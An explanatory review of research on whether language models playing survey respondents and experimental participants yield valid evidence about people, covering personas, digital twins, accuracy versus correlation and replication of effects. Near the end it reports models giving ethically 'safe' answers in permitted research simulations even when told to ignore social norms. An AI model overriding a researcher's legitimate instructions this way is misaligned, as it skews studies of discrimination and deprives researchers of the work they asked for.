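# Can language models playing people tell us about people? The validity of simulated participants

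## What is a simulated participant, and what would make it evidence about people?

A simulated participant is a large language model (LLM) answering a survey, or taking part in an experiment, as if it were a person. An LLM is a program that has learned to continue a piece of text by training on very large amounts of text, and its makers usually train it further to follow instructions. Researchers give the model a description of a person, ask it a question, and record its reply in place of a human respondent's answer. A set of simulated participants meant to represent a human population is called a silicon sample. Researchers are drawn to the method mostly because it is fast and cheap, and one of the earliest studies of this kind cost $29 in computing fees. Whether such data are evidence about people depends on what someone wants to conclude from them.

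### How one answer comes about

Suppose a researcher uses a language model to study what makes people give to charity. The persona, a description of the person the model should play, usually goes into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the task. For example, it might read: "You are Dana, a 46-year-old nurse in Ohio. You rent your home and usually vote for Democrats. Answer as Dana would." The researcher then presents the stimulus, the material that the participant reacts to: "The food bank in your town has written to you. It fed 4,000 households last year and is short of money this winter." Finally, the researcher asks: "You have $20 to spare. How many dollars do you give? Reply with a whole number."

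The model returns "10", which is the whole data point. Dana does not persist afterwards, and if the researcher's program sends the same text again, the model starts again with no record of the first exchange.

The second call may return "5". The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or a fragment of one) comes next. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "10", 0.3 to "5" and 0.1 to "20". At temperature 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Near temperature zero, Dana gives $10 every time.

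This randomness is a poor substitute for the variety among people. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, asked GPT-4 the same question 100 times for each combination of persona and scenario, at temperature 1. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, estimated that, for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, the variation between repeated runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the persona leaves unexplained. A thousand calls to Dana therefore give a very precise estimate of what the model returns for this one prompt, but making more calls shrinks the error bars without adding information about nurses.

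Personas come in three main kinds. Dana is a demographic persona, described by age, job, place and politics. Some demographic personas give less detail. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) supplied only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson". A trait persona describes a disposition. In dictator games, where one player alone decides how to divide money with another, Horton and colleagues told some simulated players that they cared only about equity, others that they cared about the largest total payoff, and others that they were self-interested.

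The third kind, the digital twin, copies one real person, using a prompt that contains that person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed a public dataset of such answers, in which 2,058 people had each answered more than 500 questions over four waves. A twin is the only kind of persona that a researcher can check against a particular person, and so far twins have tracked their own person only weakly.

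### Where the idea came from

Three groups of researchers arrived at the method within a few months of one another. *Out of One, Many* (2022), by Argyle, Busby and other political scientists and computer scientists, starts from the familiar complaint that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. It argues that a model contains many biases rather than one, each belonging to some social group, and that the right description of a person would make the model express the opinions of that person's group. The paper calls this property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups.

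Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity but set no numerical threshold for any of them. Readers should be unable to tell the generated text from human text, and should be able to infer the persona's background from it. The text should follow naturally from the prompt in form and tone. Attitudes, demographics and behaviour should correlate with one another as they do in human data.

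Silicon sampling, in their sense, was a correction. GPT-3, the model they used, had learned from the internet, and internet users are not the electorate. Write V for a vote and B for a person's background. The share of people voting a certain way is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

The model's mix of backgrounds, P(B), is wrong. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the backgrounds from real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, and used the model only for P(V | B). This correction works if the model's P(V | B) is right, but reweighting the backgrounds can't ensure that.

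The simulated votes often matched the survey. For 2016, the simulated sample's average probability of voting for Donald Trump was 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the survey's respondents. But the personas included party identification. In 2020, the correlation between simulated and reported votes was 1.00 among strong partisans and 0.02 among pure independents, so some of the success came from personas that nearly gave the answer. Argyle and colleagues ran two other studies, one on the words that partisans use for each other and one on correlations across a dozen survey questions. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, later re-examined the study of correlations to see whether other settings would change its conclusions.

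Aher and colleagues moved from surveys to experiments. Whereas Alan Turing's test is of whether a machine can pass for one person, their "Turing Experiment" tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a whole sample of participants. They simulated four classic studies with several GPT models. The larger models reproduced the established findings on the ultimatum game (in which people reject unfair offers of money), on misleading sentences, and on obedience in the manner of Stanley Milgram's electric-shock study. The fourth study concerned the wisdom of crowds, where many people's rough guesses average out to something accurate. The newer models, including GPT-4, failed to reproduce this because their individual answers were too accurate, with most simulated participants giving the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 degrees centigrade.

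The economists' version came from Horton and colleagues, who coined *Homo silicus* as a companion to *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. In one of their experiments, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of participants in the original 1986 study called this unfair or very unfair. GPT-4's answers varied with the persona's politics and with the size of the increase, which the original study had not tested. Horton and colleagues see such work as closer to economic theory than to data collection. They consider it a cheap way to find out what is worth testing, and say its results still need to be confirmed in people.

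Ahn and colleagues found 77 papers that propose, deploy or test LLM stand-ins for people. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the start-up Simile reached a valuation of $2 billion within about a year of its founding, and that the pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. By Simile's own figures, its accuracy is between 85% and 99%. The polling firm Gallup, a partner of Simile, is running its own tests of the method (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*).

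### Effects and validity

Much of this work concerns experiments. Suppose the researcher writes a second version of the food bank's letter, adding a paragraph about one named family, and randomly assigns each participant to read one of the two letters. If readers of the plain letter give $6.00 on average and readers of the family letter give $7.50, the treatment effect is the difference, $1.50.

To compare effects across studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of answers within the groups. The result is Cohen's d. If the standard deviation is $5.00, then d = 1.50 / 5.00 = 0.30, which most psychologists would call small. Suppose a silicon sample produces the same two averages, but its answers vary less, with a standard deviation of $2.50. Then d = 0.60. The standardised effect has doubled,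 although the treatment changed the gifts by the same amount of money. This is a practical worry, because LLM answers varied less than human ones in half a dozen comparisons listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026).

Methodologists group the possible problems under three types of validity. Construct validity is whether the number measures what it is meant to measure, here whether dollars typed in reply to a hypothetical letter capture generosity. Internal validity is whether the family's story caused the extra $1.50, rather than something that changed along with it, such as the length of the letter or the kind of Dana the model portrays. External validity is whether the effect would appear outside this experiment, with other charities, real money and real nurses. In a human study, external validity usually concerns how far results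 from some people generalize to others. A simulated study has no human participants, so applying its results to any people at all requires an argument.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Researchers studying how AI systems behave can run these same experiments whether or not the model resembles anyone. As *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out, the need for resemblance depends on the claim. It also helps to distinguish four kinds of claims about people.

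**What people answer.** To support the claim that people like Dana would give about $6, a researcher has to ask a real sample the same question and compare the answers. Ahn and colleagues distinguish between matching the average answer, the whole distribution of answers, and each individual's answer. Shuffling the answers among the twins would leave the average and the distribution unchanged but attach the predictions to the wrong people. Of the 52 empirical papers in Ahn and colleagues' review that apply such predictions, 35 checked nothing beyond averages. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), concluded that surveys of digital twins estimate even overall public opinion poorly.

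**How much a treatment changes their answers.** Accurate answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for estimating a treatment's effect correctly. If every simulated gift is $2 too high under both letters, the errors cancel and the estimated effect is still the correct $1.50. If the gifts are 50 cents too low under the plain letter and 50 cents too high under the family letter, the average error is zero but the estimated effect is $2.50. Hullman and colleagues explain that small errors can bias the result when they are correlated with the variable under study. They cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis built on them had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Validation therefore requires comparing simulated effects with effects measured in people, preferably in experiments that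 the model cannot have read about in training.

To study **how a trait relates to behaviour** with simulated participants, the researcher writes the trait into the prompt. When Horton and colleagues told simulated players to care only about equity, the players chose equal splits, which shows that the model follows instructions. In human studies, a questionnaire measures the trait imperfectly, and many agreeable people do disagreeable things. The link between personal details and answers can therefore be much stronger in simulations than in people. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, including each person's values, and compared the personas' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The personal details explained 19% of the variance in the human answers. In the personas' answers, they produced variance equal to 62%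 of that human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. A claim about a trait therefore needs a correlation from people whose trait and behaviour have both been measured.

**Why people act as they do.** A model asked why Dana gave $10 will produce a fluent explanation, perhaps about sympathy for the family. Some researchers treat such explanations as evidence of people's motives. Hullman and colleagues advise caution, because LLMs' explanations can leave out parts of the input that demonstrably changed the answer. Even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't show why people give, since two very different processes can produce the same gift. Evidence that sympathy motivates giving would come from an experiment, which researchers could use a simulation to help design, that raises or lowers people's sympathy and finds that their gifts change with it.

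### Measuring people and forecasting them

One reply to all this is that if a prediction works, nobody needs to know how. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks whether an opinion poll is a measurement or a forecast. For Recht, a measurement must refer to something real and quantifiable, while a forecast predicts a quantity that can later be observed, such as a count of ballots. A forecaster doesn't have to talk to anyone, and some experts predict elections from economic growth, incumbency and the president's approval rating. Recht thinks LLMs are excellent at prediction, but that the academic dispute over silicon samples is about measurement and construct validity.

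On this view, a forecast needs little more than a good record on the right kind of question. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, in 14 US Senate races in 2026, synthetic polls missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points and same-day polling averages by 6.4, on a measure that gives large misses more weight. Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it has an interest in that result, but election results are public and anyone can redo the calculation. Even a good record on elections would be little evidence that forecasts about letters from food banks are accurate.

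A measurement has to depend on the thing it measures. If nurses in Ohio become more generous next month, a survey of nurses can pick up the change because the nurses who changed are the ones answering. The prompt for a simulated nurse stays the same, and the model's reply depends on text that people wrote before its training ended and on whatever the researcher adds. The model may still give the right figure, but that figure would be a good guess rather than a measurement.

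Human polls also involve modeling. As Recht points out, pollsters cannot get truly random samples, and they use predictive models to adjust the samples they get. When Pew's simulated and human samples disagreed, Recht asked which one was right. That is a fair question about online survey panels, but a poll still differs from a simulation because, however heavily the pollster weights the data, it contains people's answers, which can contradict the pollster's model.

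How much the missing link matters depends on the claim. A charity choosing between two letters needs only a forecast, which it can check against next month's donations. But if a psychologist claims that sympathy explains those donations, the totals can't settle whether that is true, so a record of accurate forecasts can't make up for the missing link.

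## How closely do simulated answers match those of real people?

Claims about what people answer are the easiest of the four kinds to check. Comparing real and simulated answers shows their fidelity, which is how closely simulated data match human data on a stated quantity. Statistical realism is fidelity of the answers themselves rather than of treatment effects. A silicon sample may match the overall human average but not the results for subgroups or the answers of individuals.

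### Population averages

Simulated averages can be close to human ones on questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes a first test in which simulated answers to frequently asked political questions came within four percentage points of the human figures, about the margin of error of a poll of 600 people. But Smith reported that Pew's digital twins did poorly even on averages.

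Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested a model on new questions, which published polls couldn't help it answer. They ran 19 preregistered studies, fixing their outcomes and basic analysis in advance. The 164 outcomes covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and political news. The 1,784 participants came from Twin-2K-500, the public dataset of survey answers that Toubia and colleagues built and Ahn and colleagues analysed. GPT-4.1 received all of each participant's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and then answered the new questions as that person.

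The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, averaged over the outcomes. A random sample of about eight people would typically miss the population average by the same amount, since the typical error for n people is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. (Peng and colleagues put the number at roughly ten.) A larger human sample would shrink the error, but adding more twins to the 1,784 would not, because the error comes from the model.

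More information about each person can make the simulated averages more accurate. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each. The same people answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey of American attitudes. In the revised analysis, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, personas with only demographic details missed the human averages by 0.31 standard deviations. Personas with the interview and the person's other survey answers missed by 0.16, which by the same arithmetic is about as accurate as a random sample of 40 people. The GSS is a fairly easy test, though, because well-known surveys may be in the models' training data, as Peng and colleagues point out.

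### Subgroups

An accurate average can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, so overall support is 50%. A simulation that puts support at 95% among Democrats and 5% among Republicans also arrives at 50%, although it is off by 15 points for each party. Verasight found errors of this sort even though its overall totals were accurate. The average error for subgroups was 10 points, and for the smallest subgroups it could be as much as 30.

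Pew's twins erred in the same direction as this example. They tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. An earlier Pew Research Center summary of the research also noted that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

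By contrast, *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or even reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found both patterns when it compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models shrank the differences between groups on some topics and enlarged them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. For instance, they erased differences in access to services but enlarged some differences by education, sex and race. A researcher therefore can't correct the group estimates with one rule, such as shrinking every gap by a third.

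Ratto's comparison with a simple baseline is even less favourable to the models, whose answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's overall average would have been. Across these questions, a researcher who already had that average would have estimated the views of people on low incomes more accurately by using it than by asking a model.

Accuracy was also lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins were likewise more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and also for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They call this representation bias, one of five distortions they describe. A likely cause is that training text over-represents some kinds of people.

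Part of such a gap can arise because some groups repeat their own answers less consistently than others. Park and colleagues checked for this by giving participants the same survey again two weeks later. With demographic personas, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. Adding the interview and survey answers reduced the gap to 2.7 points, smaller than the 3.5-point gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9 with the extra information.

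### Spread

A model can easily produce near-unanimous answers by accident. Suppose 70% of nurses like Dana would say yes to a question. Yes is then the most likely answer for each of them, so a model that always gives a persona's most likely answer will say yes for all of them. Each answer is a sensible guess, but together they leave out the 30% who would not say yes.

Peng and colleagues' twins varied less than the people they copied on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed four public datasets and found that the standard deviation of the simulated answers was typically 63% of the human one in Peng and colleagues' studies, 58% in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in a set of other social science experiments. The exception was the oldest model, GPT-3, whose answers for Argyle and colleagues' election-survey personas varied almost exactly as much as the respondents' own. When Park and colleagues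 gave models demographic personas, the older GPT-4o's answers also varied nearly as much as people's, but Claude Opus 5.5's had only 70% of the human spread. So researchers can't assume that newer models will correct this lack of variation.

Simulated attitudes also hang together too well. A persona that the prompt describes as conservative tends to give the conservative answer to everything, and real conservatives don't. Park and colleagues measured this on the GSS with Claude Opus 5.5:

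| Measure | Demographic personas | Interview and survey personas | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation that lies along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

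A political scientist who relied on the demographic personas would conclude that ideology is about twice as closely tied to people's attitudes as it is. The richer personas more than halved each gap in the table, but the remaining errors are large enough to mislead a study of how attitudes cluster.

Simulated answers can come closer to the spread of people's answers while their averages become less accurate. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on the participants' earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues calculated that the spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human figure. However, the error in the average answer also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

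### How 85% and 0.20 can both be true

The best-known figure in favour of digital twins comes from the first version of a study by Park and colleagues, which used GPT-4o. They reported that simulations built from interviews reproduced people's General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues reported a similar figure, 88%, for Twin-2K-500. Peng and colleagues later studied the Twin-2K-500 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and the people's own, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

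Accuracy measures how close each prediction comes to the person's answer. Peng and colleagues calculate the correlation separately for each question, and it shows whether people who gave higher answers also have twins who gave higher answers.

Here is an invented case in which both numbers hold. A survey asks 100 people a yes-or-no question, and 70 say yes. Two weeks later, 80 of the 100 give the same answer. A model predicts "no" for 24 people and "yes" for the other 76. It is right about 11 of the 24 and 57 of the 76, or 68 people in total. Dividing 68 by the 80 people who gave the same answer twice gives 85%.

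If the model had picked its 24 noes at random, about 7 would have been correct. It found 11, so it knows something about who says no, but not much. The correlation is the share of people for whom both answers are no, minus the share expected by chance, divided by a term for the spread of each set of answers:

r = (0.11 − 0.30 × 0.24) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.24 × 0.76) = 0.19

A rule that predicts "yes" for everyone would correctly predict 70 people's answers, which is 87.5% of human consistency and higher than the model's score. But because the rule makes the same prediction for everyone, its predictions have no correlation with people's answers.

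On the GSS questions in Park and colleagues' current analysis, always choosing the sample's most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, while people give the same answer when asked again 79.5% of the time. A guess that ignores the person therefore reaches 75% of human consistency. Demographic personas are right 60.4% of the time, barely better than that guess. Personas with interviews and survey answers reach 72.8%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between the guess and people's own consistency. This is a real achievement, and the comparison shows it better than the 85% figure does.

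Ahn and colleagues ran the corresponding test on four datasets, using the other participants' average answer as the guess. They also calculated how much of the variation around each question's average the models explained. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores zero on this measure.

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation among people explained |
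|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the twins every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a researcher can compute the average only after asking people the question, and by then has less need of twins. Some researchers leave such baselines out for this reason. But the baseline shows that a high accuracy score is no evidence that a twin resembles its own person, since a prediction that contains nothing specific to that person scores higher.

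It also matters how a correlation is calculated. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues correlated the answers across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. Most people rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a model that gives everyone the average personality will still match the highs and lows of most people's profiles. On the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits, Park and colleagues' demographic personas reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as if every participant had been assigned the sample mean.

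### The retest ceiling

A correlation of 0.20 would be less disappointing if people's answers were mostly random. Someone who picks 4 today and 5 next month on the same question hasn't necessarily changed their mind, and no model could predict that kind of random variation. Researchers can measure it by asking the same people the same question twice.

The fourth wave of Twin-2K-500 repeated 88 earlier questions, so people's answers can be compared with their own earlier ones. Ahn and colleagues took the 49 questions with suitable answer scales, subtracted each question's average, and compared each person's two answers, typically given about four weeks apart. They estimate that 61.2% of the variation among people was stable, which is the most a perfect predictor could explain, and that the other 38.8% was noise. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3% of the variation, about an eleventh of that maximum.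 In terms of correlation, the model reached 0.23 out of a possible 0.78.

A person's own earlier answer doesn't reach the ceiling either, because it also contains noise. With the stable share at 61.2%, the earlier answer explains 0.612 squared, or about 37%, of the variation in the later one. So a model could in principle predict people better than their own past answers do, and score above "100% of human consistency". The models in these four datasets are far from doing so.

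Simulated answers mostly miss how people react to particular questions. Some people give higher answers than others to nearly everything, but this general tendency accounts for only 6.4 points of the stable 61.2. The other 54.8 points come from reactions to specific questions, as when someone objects to hiring algorithms but doesn't mind targeted advertising. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency and a tenth of the specific reactions. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the specific reactions, so these reactions are predictable in principle.

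### What a longer persona adds

A model can't predict a person's answers very accurately from demographic details alone. Ahn and colleagues cite Hu and Collier's 2024 finding that the variables researchers put in personas explain less than 10% of the variation in people's own answers on many tasks. Suchecki and Florès's 19% was for personas that also included each person's values. Even a model that made perfect use of a persona like Dana's would be wrong about many nurses, because nurses in Ohio disagree with one another.

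The hope for digital twins was that hundreds of earlier answers would supply the rest. Peng and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4.1 either nothing about the person, 14 demographic facts or the full record:

| Information in the persona | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers scored 0.629 for accuracy. The full record did not significantly improve accuracy over the demographic facts, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the full-record twins put the two people in the right order. On the actual question about lack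 of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91. So a twin might help a company decide which customers to contact first but be no use for estimating how any one of them feels.

Peng and colleagues call two related failures insufficient individuation and stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from their humans' answers, but only 0.175 away from those of the model with no persona and 0.132 away from those of the demographic twins. The first of these distances somewhat overstates the problem, because participants in Twin-2K-500 reproduced their own answers with only about 82% accuracy. Even a perfect copy of a person would therefore differ somewhat from that person's recorded answers.

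Park and colleagues ran a version of the test that also measured how consistently people answered. Their simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person being simulated only 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. The people gave the same answers 80% of the time when asked again. The extra information made the simulations less generic and more like the individual, which mostly did not happen with Peng and colleagues' twins.

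The most likely reason for the difference is that Park and colleagues' personas contained more material related to the questions. The researchers removed the target question and near-duplicates of the interview questions, but the survey personas still included the person's other GSS answers. The interview contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored GSS questions, and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. By contrast, answers to a personality test and some pricing questions are little help in predicting whether a person would share a particular news article.

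Ahn and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for policies, the question-specific reactions that the model recovered accounted for 13.4 points of the variation among people. On 29 questions about other topics, they accounted for only 0.4 points, although people's reactions to those questions were nearly as stable.

The studies also used different models. Nobody in these studies ran Claude Opus 5.5 on Peng and colleagues' questions, so some of Park and colleagues' advantage may come from the newer model. But Peng and colleagues did try GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, the start-up that sells AI twins, and a fourth author holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, and revised the analysis afterwards.

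Some of the missing information was in the personas, but the language models either did not use it or misinterpreted it. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same records. It explained 9.0% of the variation among people in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, but its predictions still relied on information in the records.

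Language models improve with the same kind of help. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude Opus 5.5's without such training. The gain doesn't seem to carry over to new questions. In the collection of social science experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variation among people in the studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in new studies, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8%.

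### Errors with a direction

Blandness and stereotyping occur when the model fails to use what the persona contains, while Peng and colleagues' other two distortions, ideological bias and hyper-rationality, are tendencies the model adds. The twins were more likely than the people they were modeled on to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare. They also viewed technology more favorably, accepting algorithms in hiring more readily and finding online ad targeting less intrusive.

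This isn't simply a lean to the left. On 92 GSS questions related to ideology, Park and colleagues found almost no average shift in either direction. A company that surveyed twins about a new hiring algorithm could still overestimate how favorably applicants will react, and checking the twins for political balance wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Hyper-rationality means the twins know too much and reason too well. They tended to answer questions with correct answers perfectly, as the newer models did when Aher and colleagues asked about the melting point of aluminium. They did so even though their long personas included the person's own test results.

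Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games, including the dictator game, for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions of their choices were off by 0.27 on average when the model used demographic personas, and by 0.29 when the personas included two-hour interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played a second time, so their choices were partly predictable, but the interviews didn't help the model predict them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is involved.

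Twins can also look more human than they are when the test is famous. People tend to stick with whatever option a form has already selected, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but failed to reproduce it in a new version the researchers designed. The results probably differed because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

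## Do simulated experiments find the effects that real ones find?

Only a comparison with real experiments can show whether the errors in simulated answers cancel out when a treatment effect is calculated. The best evidence that simulated experiments can work comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 play samples of Americans in each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

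The simulated and real effects were strongly correlated. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used a slightly different version of the archive, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read about in training, it was 0.90. Pooled forecasts from people were about as accurate as GPT-4's, a demanding comparison because pooling cancels much of the error in individual guesses. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also did well.

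But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to a commentary on the study by the economist Steve Bickley. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, so the two probably make somewhat different mistakes. GPT-4 predicted effects somewhat better for white and Republican samples, whereas Pew's digital twins were especially error-prone about Republicans' opinions. The models and questions differed, but this is a hint that a simulation can be worse at predicting a group's opinions and better at predicting its reactions to an experiment.

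Personas may add little to the accuracy of these predictions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, without playing any participants. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was only one experiment, but if GPT-4 can predict results this well when asked directly, its success with simulated participants may also come from forecasting, in Recht's sense.

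### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation describes how well hundreds of predictions line up with hundreds of results, but a researcher usually wants to know about one. Suppose the effects of charity letters, on a 100-point scale of willingness to give, average 3 points and have a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that someone has already corrected the predictions for inflation. With a correlation of 0.85, the standard deviation of the remaining error is

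5 × √(1 − 0.85²) = 2.6 points.

If a letter has a predicted effect of 3 points, its real effect would fall between about −2 and 8 points in 95% of cases. The letter might have more than twice the predicted effect, or a small negative one.

The correlation also depends on how much the effects differ from one another. Telling a strong treatment from a useless one is easier than ranking ten decent letters. Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined a second archive of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. The correlations there were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A charity choosing among versions of a letter faces a task more like a megastudy, so 0.85 probably overstates the correlation it would get.

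A correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. If three treatments have real effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and the predictions are 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1. But the predictions are off by 4 points on average, the same error as predicting no effect for any of the treatments.

If a simulation doubles every effect, the ranking stays the same, so a charity using it to compare letters would still send the best one. Someone could also use the ranking to find harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. But a researcher planning a human study needs to know the size of the effect. The usual rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is 16/d² people per group, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. If the simulation gives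 d = 0.4 and the true value is 0.2, the researcher will recruit 100 people per group when the study needs 400.

### Agreement with published findings

Another way to score a simulation is to count how often its results match those of published studies. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) did this for 156 psychology and management experiments in which participants read about an invented situation and say how they would respond. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects. The work involved nearly 700 tests of main effects, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. The team adapted the materials for the models, adding explanations and instructions meant to simulate a more varied population, partly because a model would sometimes give identical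 answers on every run.

The models did worse on interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, the family letter might raise gifts only from parents. Cui and colleagues' models reproduced 46% to 63% of the interactions they tested. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found an even larger gap in research on media effects, with 84 of 111 main effects reproduced (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). According to the paper, interactions also replicate poorly in people, because detecting them takes larger samples. But a shortage of simulated participants probably doesn't explain the models' results, since researchers can easily generate more. Either many of the original interactions were flukes or the models failed to reproduce real ones.

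The choice of model also matters. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management, the study of decisions such as how much stock to order. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reproduced seven of the nine, while the 7-billion-parameter version failed on six.

Cui and colleagues' models were much less successful at replicating studies of race, gender and ethics. Li Ning, who led the research, told Tsinghua University that the models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when told to ignore social norms. Li blamed the safeguards that companies build into them. In an experiment on hiring discrimination, such a model could treat every applicant fairly, and the researcher would conclude that employers don't discriminate.

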